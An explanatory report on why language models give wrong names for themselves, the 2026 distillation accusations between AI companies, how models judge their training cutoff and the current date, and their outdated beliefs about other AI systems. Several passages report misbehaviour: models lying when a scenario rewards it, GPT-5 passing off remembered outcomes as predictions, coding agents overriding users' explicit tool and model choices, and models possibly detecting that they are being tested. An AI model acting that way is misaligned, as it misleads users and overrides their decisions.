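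Companies do reuse one another's work, but the name a model gives for itself is not the best evidence of it. Li and colleagues mention Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. A developer noticed from the model's structure that it used the architecture of Meta's LLaMA, with two tensors (named blocks of numbers in the model) renamed and no credit given.

Web text explains many of the other cases. iFlytek said Spark's output mentioned OpenAI because companies train on the same public datasets, such as Common Crawl, which contain links to OpenAI's site. iFlytek had an obvious interest in this explanation, but the OLMo-3 results show that the mechanism is real. A base model that no company has named will often generate text that identifies it as GPT.

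Li and colleagues consider poor fine-tuning the main reason a model gives the wrong name, since a model without explicit guidance falls back on patterns from pretraining. Zhong's comparisons support this view. Answers from Claude and other teacher models changed the names given by the base versions of Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma-4 31B far more than those given by the post-trained versions. But weak post-training can explain only why a model gets its name wrong, not why Kimi K2.5 says "Claude" when ChatGPT is the most common name in web text.

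### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Distillation could explain why a model takes itself for another company's model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought |
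|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic based the accusation on account records and did not cite the models' claims about themselves. It linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. The request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its product plans. The announcement describes this evidence but does not include the underlying records.

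TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies had yet responded publicly. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back a competitor.

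After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, the White House official Michael Kratsios also accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that the evidence was lacking (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

China's Ministry of Commerce called the US charges baseless in fact and in law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The ministry also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the ministry's statement as the first direct response from the Chinese government.

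Because of the export-control suspension, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days when K3 came out. The Fable claim is still possible despite the short time, since Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

In September Anthropic made a different accusation. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), it claimed that Chinese AI companies had sent their customers' prompts to Claude and passed off its replies as their own. If so, when a customer asked such a service for its name and got the answer "Claude", the answer may have been correct because Claude had written it.

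### What a wrong name says about distillation

Journalists have treated the names as evidence in this dispute. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes Kimi K2.5 calling itself Claude as a signal that Moonshot trained it on data from Anthropic. Zhong considers such evidence weak, because the pretraining mix affects the name a model gives, a little fine-tuning can change it, and post-training can suppress it. A company could distil another's model heavily and then train its own model to give the right name every time.

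The false names also match the accusations poorly. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mostly names OpenAI. If a false name proved distillation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have been distilled from both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, since it has called itself both in Chinese. A commenter on *Some models don’t identify with their official name* asked whether Anthropic had trained Claude on DeepSeek's Chinese output, and another thought this extremely unlikely. Web text offers a simpler explanation, since Claude's training data include text by other models and a question in Chinese makes the names of Chinese assistants more likely. However, the language of the question doesn't fully explain the false names. In the August sweep, a Claude model also introduced itself as DeepSeek-V3 in Russian, and another claimed in Chinese to be Alibaba's Qwen.

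The consistency of the errors is more informative than their number. When a model gives varied false names, as Perceptron Mk1 does, the errors suggest only that it has learned that it is an AI assistant. A model that gives the same false name nearly every time must have learned something that favours that name. Ordinary web text may be enough to explain why a model claims to be ChatGPT. It seems less likely to explain why a model claims to be Claude, because OLMo-3-32B, before any tuning, claimed to be GPT six times as often as it claimed to be Claude. Earlier versions of Kimi claimed to be Claude more often than GPT.

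Training on Claude's outputs would account for this reversal, and it fits Anthropic's records. But this does not show how Moonshot obtained the outputs. The company might have queried Claude directly, bought data from someone else, or collected transcripts users had posted online. Zhong's results suggest that replacing "Claude" with "Kimi" throughout the data would not have prevented the errors, because student models learned the name from text that never contained it.

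The 40% figure for how often Kimi K3 claims to be Claude comes from only ten answers. Berczi and Kim (2026), in *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, asked K3 directly who it was on 17 July, the day after its release, and it answered "Claude" four times. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 17% and 69%. When they asked again three days later, K3 gave its own name in all ten runs, and it never claimed to be Claude in 40 further answers. They suspect that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

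Berczi and Kim also describe a study in which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote the beginning of K3's reply and let the model continue. K3 produced identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which programmers use to request a particular Claude version. Greenblatt found no claims to be Claude in 48 answers each from a Qwen and a GPT model, though most of K3's claims came from a single wording of the question.

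Real Claude models never describe themselves with these identifiers, so K3 is unlikely to have learned them from Claude's introductions. The identifiers could have come from records stored alongside Claude's answers, which would suggest distillation, or from public code. The mention of Opus 4.5 does not identify the teacher either, since Zhong's students usually named an older version than the one they learned from.

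### Whether the name changes the answers

Berczi and Kim tested whether a model that calls itself Claude also behaves like Claude. They gave seven Chinese and Western models a one-line system prompt, such as "You are Claude", and compared their answers with and without it. The prompt should bring out Claude's behaviour if a model has learned Claude as a separate character, but should change little besides the name if the model has learned only that.

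GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave uncensored answers on six topics that China's government restricts 17% of the time by default and 85% of the time as Claude. Telling it that a Western company had developed it, without mentioning Claude, raised the figure from 17% to between 62% and 81%. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from what the name "Claude" implies about the developer's country.

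The tests of honesty gave a similar result. In five scenarios that promised GLM a reward for lying, such as a hiring manager who would hire only candidates who claimed to have finished a task, it lied in as many as 69% of its answers without a system prompt and in 22% when given the identity of Claude. A system prompt containing only the date cut the rate to 43%. Other assistant identities, including GLM's own, lowered it to between 20% and 40%, so the name Claude did not clearly reduce lying more than other names did.

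When GLM answered as Claude, its style only partly matched Claude's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 88% of its honest answers in these scenarios with phrases like "I want to be direct with you", and GLM's use of them rose from 12% to 42%. But GLM also wrote "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers and used em-dashes in 93%, compared with 1% and 0% of Sonnet's. Berczi and Kim infer that GLM had learned a stereotype of how Claude talks, though the comparison is exploratory because they chose the phrases by hand.

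Kimi K3 hardly changed. It lied in about 1% of answers with or without Claude's name, and its style stayed the same. Its default behaviour on the safety tests resembled Claude's but also GPT-5.2's, and it used Claude's typical honesty phrases about an eighth as often as Sonnet did. Berczi and Kim suggest that any material from Claude had blended into Kimi's single default character. The political questions were inconclusive because Moonshot's servers blocked 40 of the 48 requests before they reached the model.

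Zhong trained a name into a model and found an equally shallow change in the other direction. After training on Claude's answers, a large Qwen model claimed to be Claude 40.3% of the time, but it did not adopt Claude's positions on 20 sensitive questions about China. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers about the island, while Claude hedged every time. A user who hears "I'm Claude" from another company's model therefore learns little about how it will behave.

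### The dispute over the word "confusion"

Li and colleagues call all such errors "identity confusion". *Some models don't identify with their official name* warns against using that term for every case. A *persona*, the character a model presents, may be able to run on more than one model. If Claude's character ran on Moonshot's weights, it would arguably have a valid claim to still be Claude. The claim would be weaker for a persona that depends closely on its original weights.

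The argument works better for "I am Claude" than for "Anthropic trained me." "I am Claude" may refer to a character, and whether a character survives a change of weights is partly a question of definition. "Anthropic trained me" is a historical claim, and it is false if Moonshot trained the model, however much the model behaves like Claude. Most of the identity tests cover the maker as well as the name, so many of the errors found would still be errors even if the argument is right.

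The objection also depends on a persona having moved from one model to another, and there is little evidence that one has. Kimi K3 did not take on Claude's manner when told it was Claude, GLM produced a stereotype, and Zhong's Qwen model kept its own politics. Still, "confusion" is a poor description because it covers both a model that consistently gives one false name and a model that gives a new name each time, and these failures probably have different causes.

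### Naming the model and training its identity

The easiest remedy is to put the right name in the system prompt. In the toy example, a prompt that multiplied the odds of the right name by a further 100 would raise accuracy in the weaker language from 50% to 99%. Real models also respond strongly to assigned names. When Berczi and Kim assigned models names that were not their own, the models gave the assigned name at least 90% of the time in 29 of 38 combinations of model and name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that it was Kimi in all ten runs.

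That result also shows the limits of the remedy, because a prompt works about as well for a false name as for a true one. The new name can also introduce other errors, since models changed their claimed knowledge cutoff to match it. Models don't accept every name reliably, either. K3 accepted "You are Claude" in only five of ten runs, even though it had called itself Claude without a prompt.

Identity training puts a model's name into its weights, so the model can give it without being told it in a prompt. But the training can be narrow, removing one wrong answer while leaving others available. Several models in Berczi and Kim's study denied being ChatGPT but accepted other names, probably because developers had trained them specifically against the best-known error. Greenblatt found a sign of this in K3's hidden reasoning, which mentioned OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic when identifying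 companies that K3 should not claim as its maker.

Later training can also weaken a name that a model has learned. In *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 identified themselves reliably after post-training, but just 16 steps of fine-tuning on 1,000 human-written answers made them much less likely to give their own names. A developer can guard against this in its own models by repeating the identity examples at the end of training, but it can't do so for copies of an open model that other people fine-tune.

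## How does a model judge its training cutoff and today's date?

A model's estimate of today's date affects which AI systems it expects to exist. Claude Fable 5's training data end in January 2026. If it assumes that the date is still early 2026, it will conclude that it is Anthropic's newest model and may doubt a user who mentions Claude Fable 5.1. If it has the correct date, December 2026, it can infer that newer models have probably come out, even though its training data don't mention them.

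When the prompt gives no date, a model has to work out when its training data end and how long ago that was. The data contain evidence of their end date but not of how much time has passed since.

### The year implied by verb tense

A model can learn the present year from verb tense, because people write "In 1960 there was" but "In 2060 there will be". *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving base models the prompt "In 1960 there", varying the year, and recording the probabilities of the possible next words. It defines the *associative year* as the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" are together more likely than "was" and "were". If the past tense is more likely for 2022 but less likely for 2023, the associative year is 2023.

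Across 13 base models, the associative year differed from the end of the pretraining data by an average of 0.85 years. It was one or two years too early for eight models, exact for four and a year too late for one. When the prompt also named a month, the average error fell to 0.75 years, but the estimate for one model was five years off.

An older method, introduced by Cheng, Marone and colleagues in *Dated Data* (2024), had an average error of 2.71 years on the same models. It uses monthly versions of the same 5,000 Wikipedia articles, and the estimate is the month whose versions the model predicts best, meaning those with the lowest *perplexity*. The estimates tend to be too early because web crawls contain many old copies of pages. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose data run to December 2023, perplexity gave an estimate of May 2019 and verb tense gave 2022. Old pages probably distort the tense method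 less because a page written in 2015 rarely mentions 2022, so it has little effect on the verb that follows "In 2022 there".

A model's associative year closely follows its training text. The open model OLMo2 was pretrained in two stages, the second on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases such as "In 2022 there was" in samples of each set, and the counts implied a current year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The larger OLMo2 model's associative year moved from 2022 to 2024 between the stages. But all 13 models are small by current standards, and none has pretraining data from after 2023.

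### The year a model gives when asked

The *declarative year* is the year a model gives when asked for the year. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured it by asking in ten wordings and averaging the answers. The smaller OLMo2 base model gave 2011 on average, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, the step of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations, it answered 2023 every time. That was both the year its data ended and the most common year in the fine-tuning examples.

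They then changed the examples to find out what had produced this answer. A model fine-tuned on examples without any years still answered consistently, but it gave 2021 and assigned that answer a much lower probability. When they shifted every year in the examples by a fixed amount, such as 200 years, the model's answer shifted by the same amount. Learning to follow instructions therefore made the answer consistent, and the years in the examples largely determined which year the model gave.

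Experiments on the larger OLMo2 model suggest that the associative and declarative years come from different mechanisms, although after fine-tuning both were within a year of the data cutoff and a tester could easily mistake them for a single belief about the date. For the verb-tense task, the researchers copied a small part of the model's internal activity from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, and the predicted tense changed to match. The activity that mattered was always at the year's position in the prompt, much as it is at the name when a model recalls a fact about a person or place. For the direct question, the researchers switched off parts of the network to see which ones affected the answer. The important parts differed between wordings such as "What is the date today?" and "Current year:", and the researchers found no common pathway.

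A model may also ignore the present when a question leaves the year out. The LessWrong post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* reports that GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, answered "Yes" to the title question. It also answered "Yes" when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. A person would normally assume that "December" meant the most recent one. The model seems to have picked a year that suited the subject, which is reasonable when continuing a history text but not when answering a question about the present.

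### Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date, but a model's knowledge may decline in steps. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They chose events that nobody could have reliably predicted, such as an actor's death on a particular date. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. The researchers then put the scores in date order and used a statistical procedure to look for sudden drops.

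Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice, from 1.25 for events up to February 2023 to 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and then to 0.05 for later events. The table compares the dates of the drops for five models with the cutoff each developer states and the cutoff each model gave when asked.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
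| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

When the models' own answers were wrong, they were too early. Of the 23 models in the full results with a published cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date than their developer and six gave the same date. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, which is the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. ChatGPT's statements of that date appear in many places on the web, so GPT-OSS may have learned it the same way other models learn ChatGPT's name.

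When a model places its training cutoff too early, it can reject questions it should be able to answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a user asked Google's Nano Banana, which had a documented cutoff of June 2025, for the main events of December 2024. The model replied that this date was in the future.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the multiple drops correspond to different phases of training, such as a large first phase that ended in early 2023 and a smaller update later. This may be true of some models, but the first drop came in February 2023 for twelve models from nine companies, which are unlikely to have all ended a phase of training in the same month. A change in the web text they share, or in the difficulty of the questions, seems more plausible. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) similarly found that accuracy on news questions fell faster after September 2021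 for every model tested. It suggests this may be because common training datasets contain too much text from before that date, and because many websites began blocking crawlers after ChatGPT's release.

Refusals also complicate the measurement. A model trained to decline questions about recent events can score zero on events it has read about. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of questions about events after its last drop, compared with 32% for GPT-OSS-120B, so a low score is weaker evidence of missing information for Claude than for GPT-OSS-120B.

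The measured cutoff also depends on the task. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, asked models to recall how markets had moved in particular months and defined the cutoff as the last month for which a model regularly offered an answer. By this measure, cutoffs were up to eight months earlier than the developers' dates.

### Why recent months look thin

A crawl made soon after a month ends misses the reviews, court cases, histories and passing references that will later discuss that month. Suppose people publish 100 pages about each month during that month and ten more in each of the next 60 months. Training data that end with January 2026 would then contain the following numbers of pages about each month.

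| Month described | Pages in the training data |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | 700 |
| January 2024 | 340 |
| January 2025 | 220 |
| January 2026 | 100 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a model tends to place its cutoff too early. If it placed its cutoff where coverage fell below half of the usual 700 pages, it would choose December 2023, two years too early. A model that corrected for this would find the last month it knew anything specific about and guess a little later.

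Old copies of web pages make the problem worse. Developers remove duplicate and near-duplicate text before training, and Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, points out that this can hide which version of a page the model was trained on. A model can therefore be trained on last month's news and still have a three-year-old account of some subject.

Partly for this reason, Anthropic publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff" for its models alongside the training data cutoff. For Claude Fable 5 both dates are January 2026, so they don't indicate that its training data is sparse for the last few months before the cutoff.

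### What models know and what they say they know

Even a model that judges its training cutoff correctly may be wrong about which earlier facts it knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, including inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. They asked about each fact in a multiple-choice question, then asked again with every option listed twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once as a guess. They scored knowledge on 1,340 of the facts, leaving out those that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Random guessing would score about 27%.

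| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it denied knowing | Knowledge ends | Claims end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 30% | Near chance throughout | 2024 |
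| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 31% | Near chance throughout | 2024 |

When asked, GPT-5 gave its cutoff as October 2024, one month later than the date OpenAI states. Both what it knew and what it claimed to know ended in the third quarter of 2024. Yet it denied knowing almost half of the scored facts from before that point, even though it answered 75% of the questions about those facts correctly. The two small Qwen models overstated their knowledge, claiming to know about 70% of the facts while scoring only slightly above chance.

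The gap between the first two columns is only approximate, because the claims cover all 2,226 facts while the scores cover only the harder 1,340. Picking the right figure from four options is also easier than knowing it. GPT-5 chose the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know it only 5% of the time. A person who vaguely remembered a price of about $55 might also pick $55.51 from a list and truthfully deny knowing the exact price. The results still show that a model's denial is a poor guide to whether it has seen a fact, but some denials may be true.

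The "knowledge ends" dates depend on the kind of fact tested and the threshold chosen. Qian and colleagues set the boundary at the last quarter in which accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and the model's score for 2015 to 2020, so thin coverage of recent months moves the boundary earlier. For Llama 3.3 70B, their boundary falls in mid-2021, more than two years before the last drop that Pęzik and colleagues found with news questions. The model was evidently trained on text about events in 2023 but did not retain that year's economic statistics.

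### Estimating today's date from the cutoff

A model that knows its cutoff still has to allow for the time before its release and the time people spend using it. Suppose its training data end in January 2026, the developer releases it six months later, and people use it evenly over the next year. The average conversation then takes place six months after release:

January 2026 + 6 months to release + 6 months of use = January 2027

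The expected date is a year past the cutoff. Conversations range from July 2026 to July 2027, and slightly more than half take place in 2027. The best single guess at the year is therefore 2027, although the model's training data contain no news from that year. The last year the training data cover heavily is 2025, which would be the wrong guess in every conversation.

The error is larger if the model also misjudges its cutoff. If thin coverage of the final months makes its training data seem to end in September 2025, and the model assumes that month is the present, its estimate of today's date will be 16 months behind on average.

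Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is close to this example. Anthropic will not retire it before 9 June 2027. If use were spread evenly over that year, the average conversation would take place in early December 2026, just over ten months after the cutoff. Real use is probably heavier at the start, because many people move to a newer model when one appears. If everyone had switched to Fable 5.1 when it launched on 1 September, the average Fable 5 conversation would have taken place around 21 July, less than six months after the cutoff.

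Other models stay in use much longer. In June 2026, Anthropic still listed Claude Opus 3, which has a training cutoff of August 2023, among its models. Researchers also keep testing older models. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) tested five models on forecasting questions that closed at least 19 months after the models' stated cutoffs. A model can't tell from its training data whether it will be replaced quickly or used for years, so a good estimate of today's date needs a wide range that extends further after the most likely date than before it.

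The same reasoning applies to whether a model is the newest. Fable 5 was the latest Claude Fable for 12 weeks. If its use were spread evenly over its first year, it would have been the latest in 23% of its conversations. If it isn't told the date, it should assume that a newer Claude Fable has probably been released.

### What stating the date fixes

The simplest remedy is to put the date in the system prompt. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) quotes the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which gives the training cutoff and the current date together. The prompt instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone from today's date. With both dates, the model can calculate how much time has passed since its cutoff instead of estimating it. Programmers using the API have to supply the date themselves.

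A model reliably uses a stated date only if its training has prepared it to do so. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller OLMo2 model with the current year in the system prompt, then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250 as the stated year. It gave the stated year in 94.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for a version fine-tuned without a dated prompt. Three recent Qwen models adopted the stated year every time, but Google's Gemma 3 27B did so in only 30% of cases. Models sometimes reject true dates too, as Gemini 3 did when told that the year was 2025.

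The associative year hardly changed. In the OLMo2 model that gave the stated year 94.6% of the time, the associative year matched the stated year in only 1.7% of cases. The model could therefore correctly answer that the year was 2058 while its choice of verb tense still implied 2030.

The 1.7% makes the problem look worse than it would be in ordinary use, because most of the 351 years were decades or centuries away. The associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so only the 12 target years in that range could match. The model matched six of those 12 (1.7% of 351), including 2029. In an ordinary deployment, a model needs to move the year forward by only one or two. Larger models may also adapt better, since Qwen3.5-27B's associative year matched the stated one in 53% of cases, though results within model families were uneven. Nobody has yet shown how often a mismatch between the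 two years causes mistakes in real conversations.

Fine-tuning on shifted dates moved the declarative year to any target, but it reliably moved the associative year only to nearby targets. Editing the model's weights directly could change either year, but changing one left the other almost unchanged.

### What a stated date leaves unchanged

Telling a model today's date does not tell it what has happened since its training cutoff. As Willison noted, Anthropic's prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Without this statement, the model would deny that he was president, because its training data included his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the statement for Claude 4.7, which had a later cutoff. A model told that it is December 2026 can infer that new AI systems exist, but it needs a list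 or a search to name them.

Telling a model an earlier date doesn't remove its later knowledge either. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before each event, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%, so it was presenting remembered facts as predictions. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o did much the same, while DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed prior knowledge slightly more often.

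Telling models to forget has also had limited success. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, told models to act as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date, then asked questions whose answers depended indirectly on later events. Llama 3.3 70B gave the answer that fitted the earlier date in 39% of cases, GPT-4o in 51% and GPT-OSS-120B in 62%. When each model first restated its assumed cutoff, these figures rose to 53%, 65% and 68%. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, under a similar instruction, still used the exact dates on which countries had ratified a NATO accession.

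Giving a model a past date can make its answers draw more on what it learned about that period. Jia gave models real economic data labelled with a date 66 months away from the true one and asked for forecasts. All six models from 2026 gave more pessimistic forecasts when the false date fell in a crisis such as that of 2008, whatever the data showed. Among the most affected models, at least 86% of responses mentioned the false year. These models had treated the date as true and used what they had learned about the period. A date after the cutoff can't have this effect, because the model has learned nothing about events from that period.

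The date in a prompt can also affect a model's performance on questions unrelated to time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models standard tests, changing only the date in the system prompt to cover every day of 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics. No date was consistently better than another. Rewording the system prompt caused about as much variation in the one model they checked, so the effect may come from any small change in the prompt rather than from the date itself.

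These shifts matter for evaluations because a request can contain a hidden date, such as the one OpenAI's API adds. GPT-5.1's scores on one science test varied by up to 4 points within a week. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend that testers remove the date where they can, or otherwise use a fixed date and report it with the results. But without a date the model has to guess, and a fixed date eventually becomes outdated, which some models may take as a sign that they are being tested.

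## What do models get wrong about other AI systems?

Even a model that knows today's date can hold outdated beliefs about other AI systems. These errors take four forms.

| Error | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Denying that a newer model exists | Telling a user that there is no Claude Fable 5.2 | Anecdotes |
| Treating a retired model as current | Writing a program that calls Gemini 1.0 | Tests of a closely related error in code |
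| Ranking rivals by old results | Placing last year's best model above its successors | A study of how well models order named systems |
| Applying old findings to present systems | Warning that chatbots invent most of their citations | Retests of the findings, but not of what models believe |

Nobody appears to have published the two most obvious tests, which are to ask models for each developer's latest release and to ask them which names in a mix of real and invented ones belong to actual models. Both would be easy to run, though the answer key would need updating every few weeks.

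### Denying that a newer model exists

In the forum thread *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that in about two sessions out of ten, a model sold as Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it did not know of the newer models and that its cutoff was in 2024. The user assumed that models know their own cutoffs and suspected that Cursor was sending requests to an older model. A reply denied this and pointed out that Claude 4's training data included text about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The denial is plausible, because Claude Sonnet 4 put its own cutoff nine months too early when Pęzik and colleagues asked. But the thread does not establish which model answered.

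An assistant that has read nothing about Claude Fable 5.2 can reasonably say that it doesn't know of that model. It can reasonably deny that the model exists only if the model would have come out before the assistant's training cutoff. An example with invented numbers shows how much the release date matters. Suppose a user mentions an unfamiliar model, and the assistant starts with a 60% chance that it came out before the cutoff, a 30% chance that it came out later, and a 10% chance that it doesn't exist. Suppose also that the assistant would recall nothing about only 1% of models released before the cutoff. The table shows what it should conclude when it recalls nothing about this one.

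| Possibility | At the start | After finding no trace | After finding no trace, if it takes its cutoff to be today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released before the cutoff | 60% | 1% | 6% |
| Released after the cutoff | 30% | 74% | 0% |
| Does not exist | 10% | 25% | 94% |

If the assistant estimates the date sensibly, it concludes that the model the user mentioned is probably real and new. If it assumes that no time has passed since its training cutoff, it rules out the correct explanation and becomes nearly certain that the user is mistaken.

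### Retired models in new code

The practical effect of these mistakes is clearest with coding agents, which use a language model to write and edit software. A program that calls a language model must identify it by an exact name. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) distinguishes aliases, such as "gpt-4o", which the provider may point to a newer build, from dated snapshots, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which stay fixed. It recommends snapshots because with an alias, a program's behaviour can change even if its code doesn't. But either kind of name stops working once the provider retires the model.

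When asked for a program that used Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote code for a library that Google had replaced. The code also called Gemini 1.0, which Google had already shut down, so the program failed the first time the user ran it. Mark McDonald, an engineer at Google DeepMind, gave this example in a June 2026 talk, Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*.

Google has tested how often its Gemini models use an old library, which is one part of this error. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) describes a test of 117 programming requests in which an answer failed if it used an old library. Without help, Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.0 Flash each passed 6.8% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28.2%. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap* reports that 3.1 Pro's pass rate rose to 96.6% when it had a "skill",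 a short file of current instructions that an agent opens when it needs them. These figures don't measure how often models choose retired model names, because a program with the new library and a dead model identifier would have passed.

But the two errors are related. Some requests that still failed with the skill asked for Gemini 2.0 by name. McDonald explained that the training data closely link this name to the old library, so the model has to override that association to write current code.

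According to Conffab, the earlier Gemini 2.5 models passed none of the requests unaided, while the later Gemini 3.5 Flash passed over 70%. McDonald says the pass rate rose because the newer model had a later training cutoff and Google had begun to include the new library in post-training. He notes that this doesn't help other companies, which can't add their own products to Gemini's training. Even 3.5 Flash needed the skill to reach 90%. The skill lists current model identifiers, so it can also go out of date, and nothing alerts users when their copy is outdated.

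Agents do not always follow a current list of models when they have one. In the forum thread *Why is Replit by default implementing depreciated LLM versions*, a user of the coding service Replit complained that the agent kept trying to connect to GPT-3.5. One commenter said that Replit's tools contain up-to-date lists, but that the models sometimes ignore them. Another suggested telling the assistant to use GPT-4o and not to modify the name, which implies that the assistant had been changing names users had chosen. These are anecdotes, and nobody has measured how often agents restore an old identifier. The advice in the thread can also mislead later models, because a model trained on it will treat GPT-4o as the recommended choice even after GPT-4o is outdated.

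Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that replaced the identifiers of retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Kim estimated that developers made 82% of these changes after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days after shutdown. Human coders classed 40% of the late changes as fixes to working products and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure. Some failures were hard to notice, such as an app identifying every dog as a golden retriever.

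Kim did not record whether a person or an agent had written the old names, so the study doesn't show that agents cause these failures. It does show that models could learn the names from source code. In 94% of cases the identifier was in the code itself, not just in a settings file or documentation. Until somebody edits it, public code like this looks like a working example when it is crawled.

A model's retirement can also happen too quickly to appear in a newer model's training data. According to Kim's dates, Anthropic gave 60 days' notice before it shut down Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026, so it announced the retirement in February. That was after Claude Fable 5's January training cutoff, and the shutdown came seven weeks before Fable 5's release. Unless Anthropic added the news late in training, Fable 5's training data did not include the retirement.

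### Why the older name wins

Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) attributes the preference for deprecated tools to the amount of text about each tool. An old tool may have ten years of tutorials, forum answers and public code behind it, while its replacement has six months of announcements and updated documentation. The model chooses the tool it has seen most often in this setting because it can't distinguish a widely documented tool from a current one.

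Microsoft's example is a new command-line tool for the SharePoint Framework, which developers use to extend SharePoint. Testers asked an agent to set up a project, and it wrote the command for the old tool from memory. When they explicitly told it to use the new one, it concluded that they were being imprecise and still used the old one. In another test, the agent considered that a new tool might have come out, but found too little support for this and returned to the standard choice. An agent could dismiss a new model's name in the same way, as in the example of the unfamiliar model.

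According to Microsoft, the problem is worse when the new tool's name resembles the old one's. Agents may mistake "the new CLI" for the one they already know, but they do not confuse Vite with webpack, two tools for building websites. Confusion should be especially likely with model names, since Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4 differ by one character, although a model can at least tell from the numbers which is newer.

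Microsoft's account covers only programming tools and gives no success rates. Google's results fit it, because models with more recent training data did better. Microsoft's advice also reflects how strong the old habit is. Its engineers found that agents follow "do not use X" more reliably than "use Y", and that giving both instructions works best.

### How models rank their rivals

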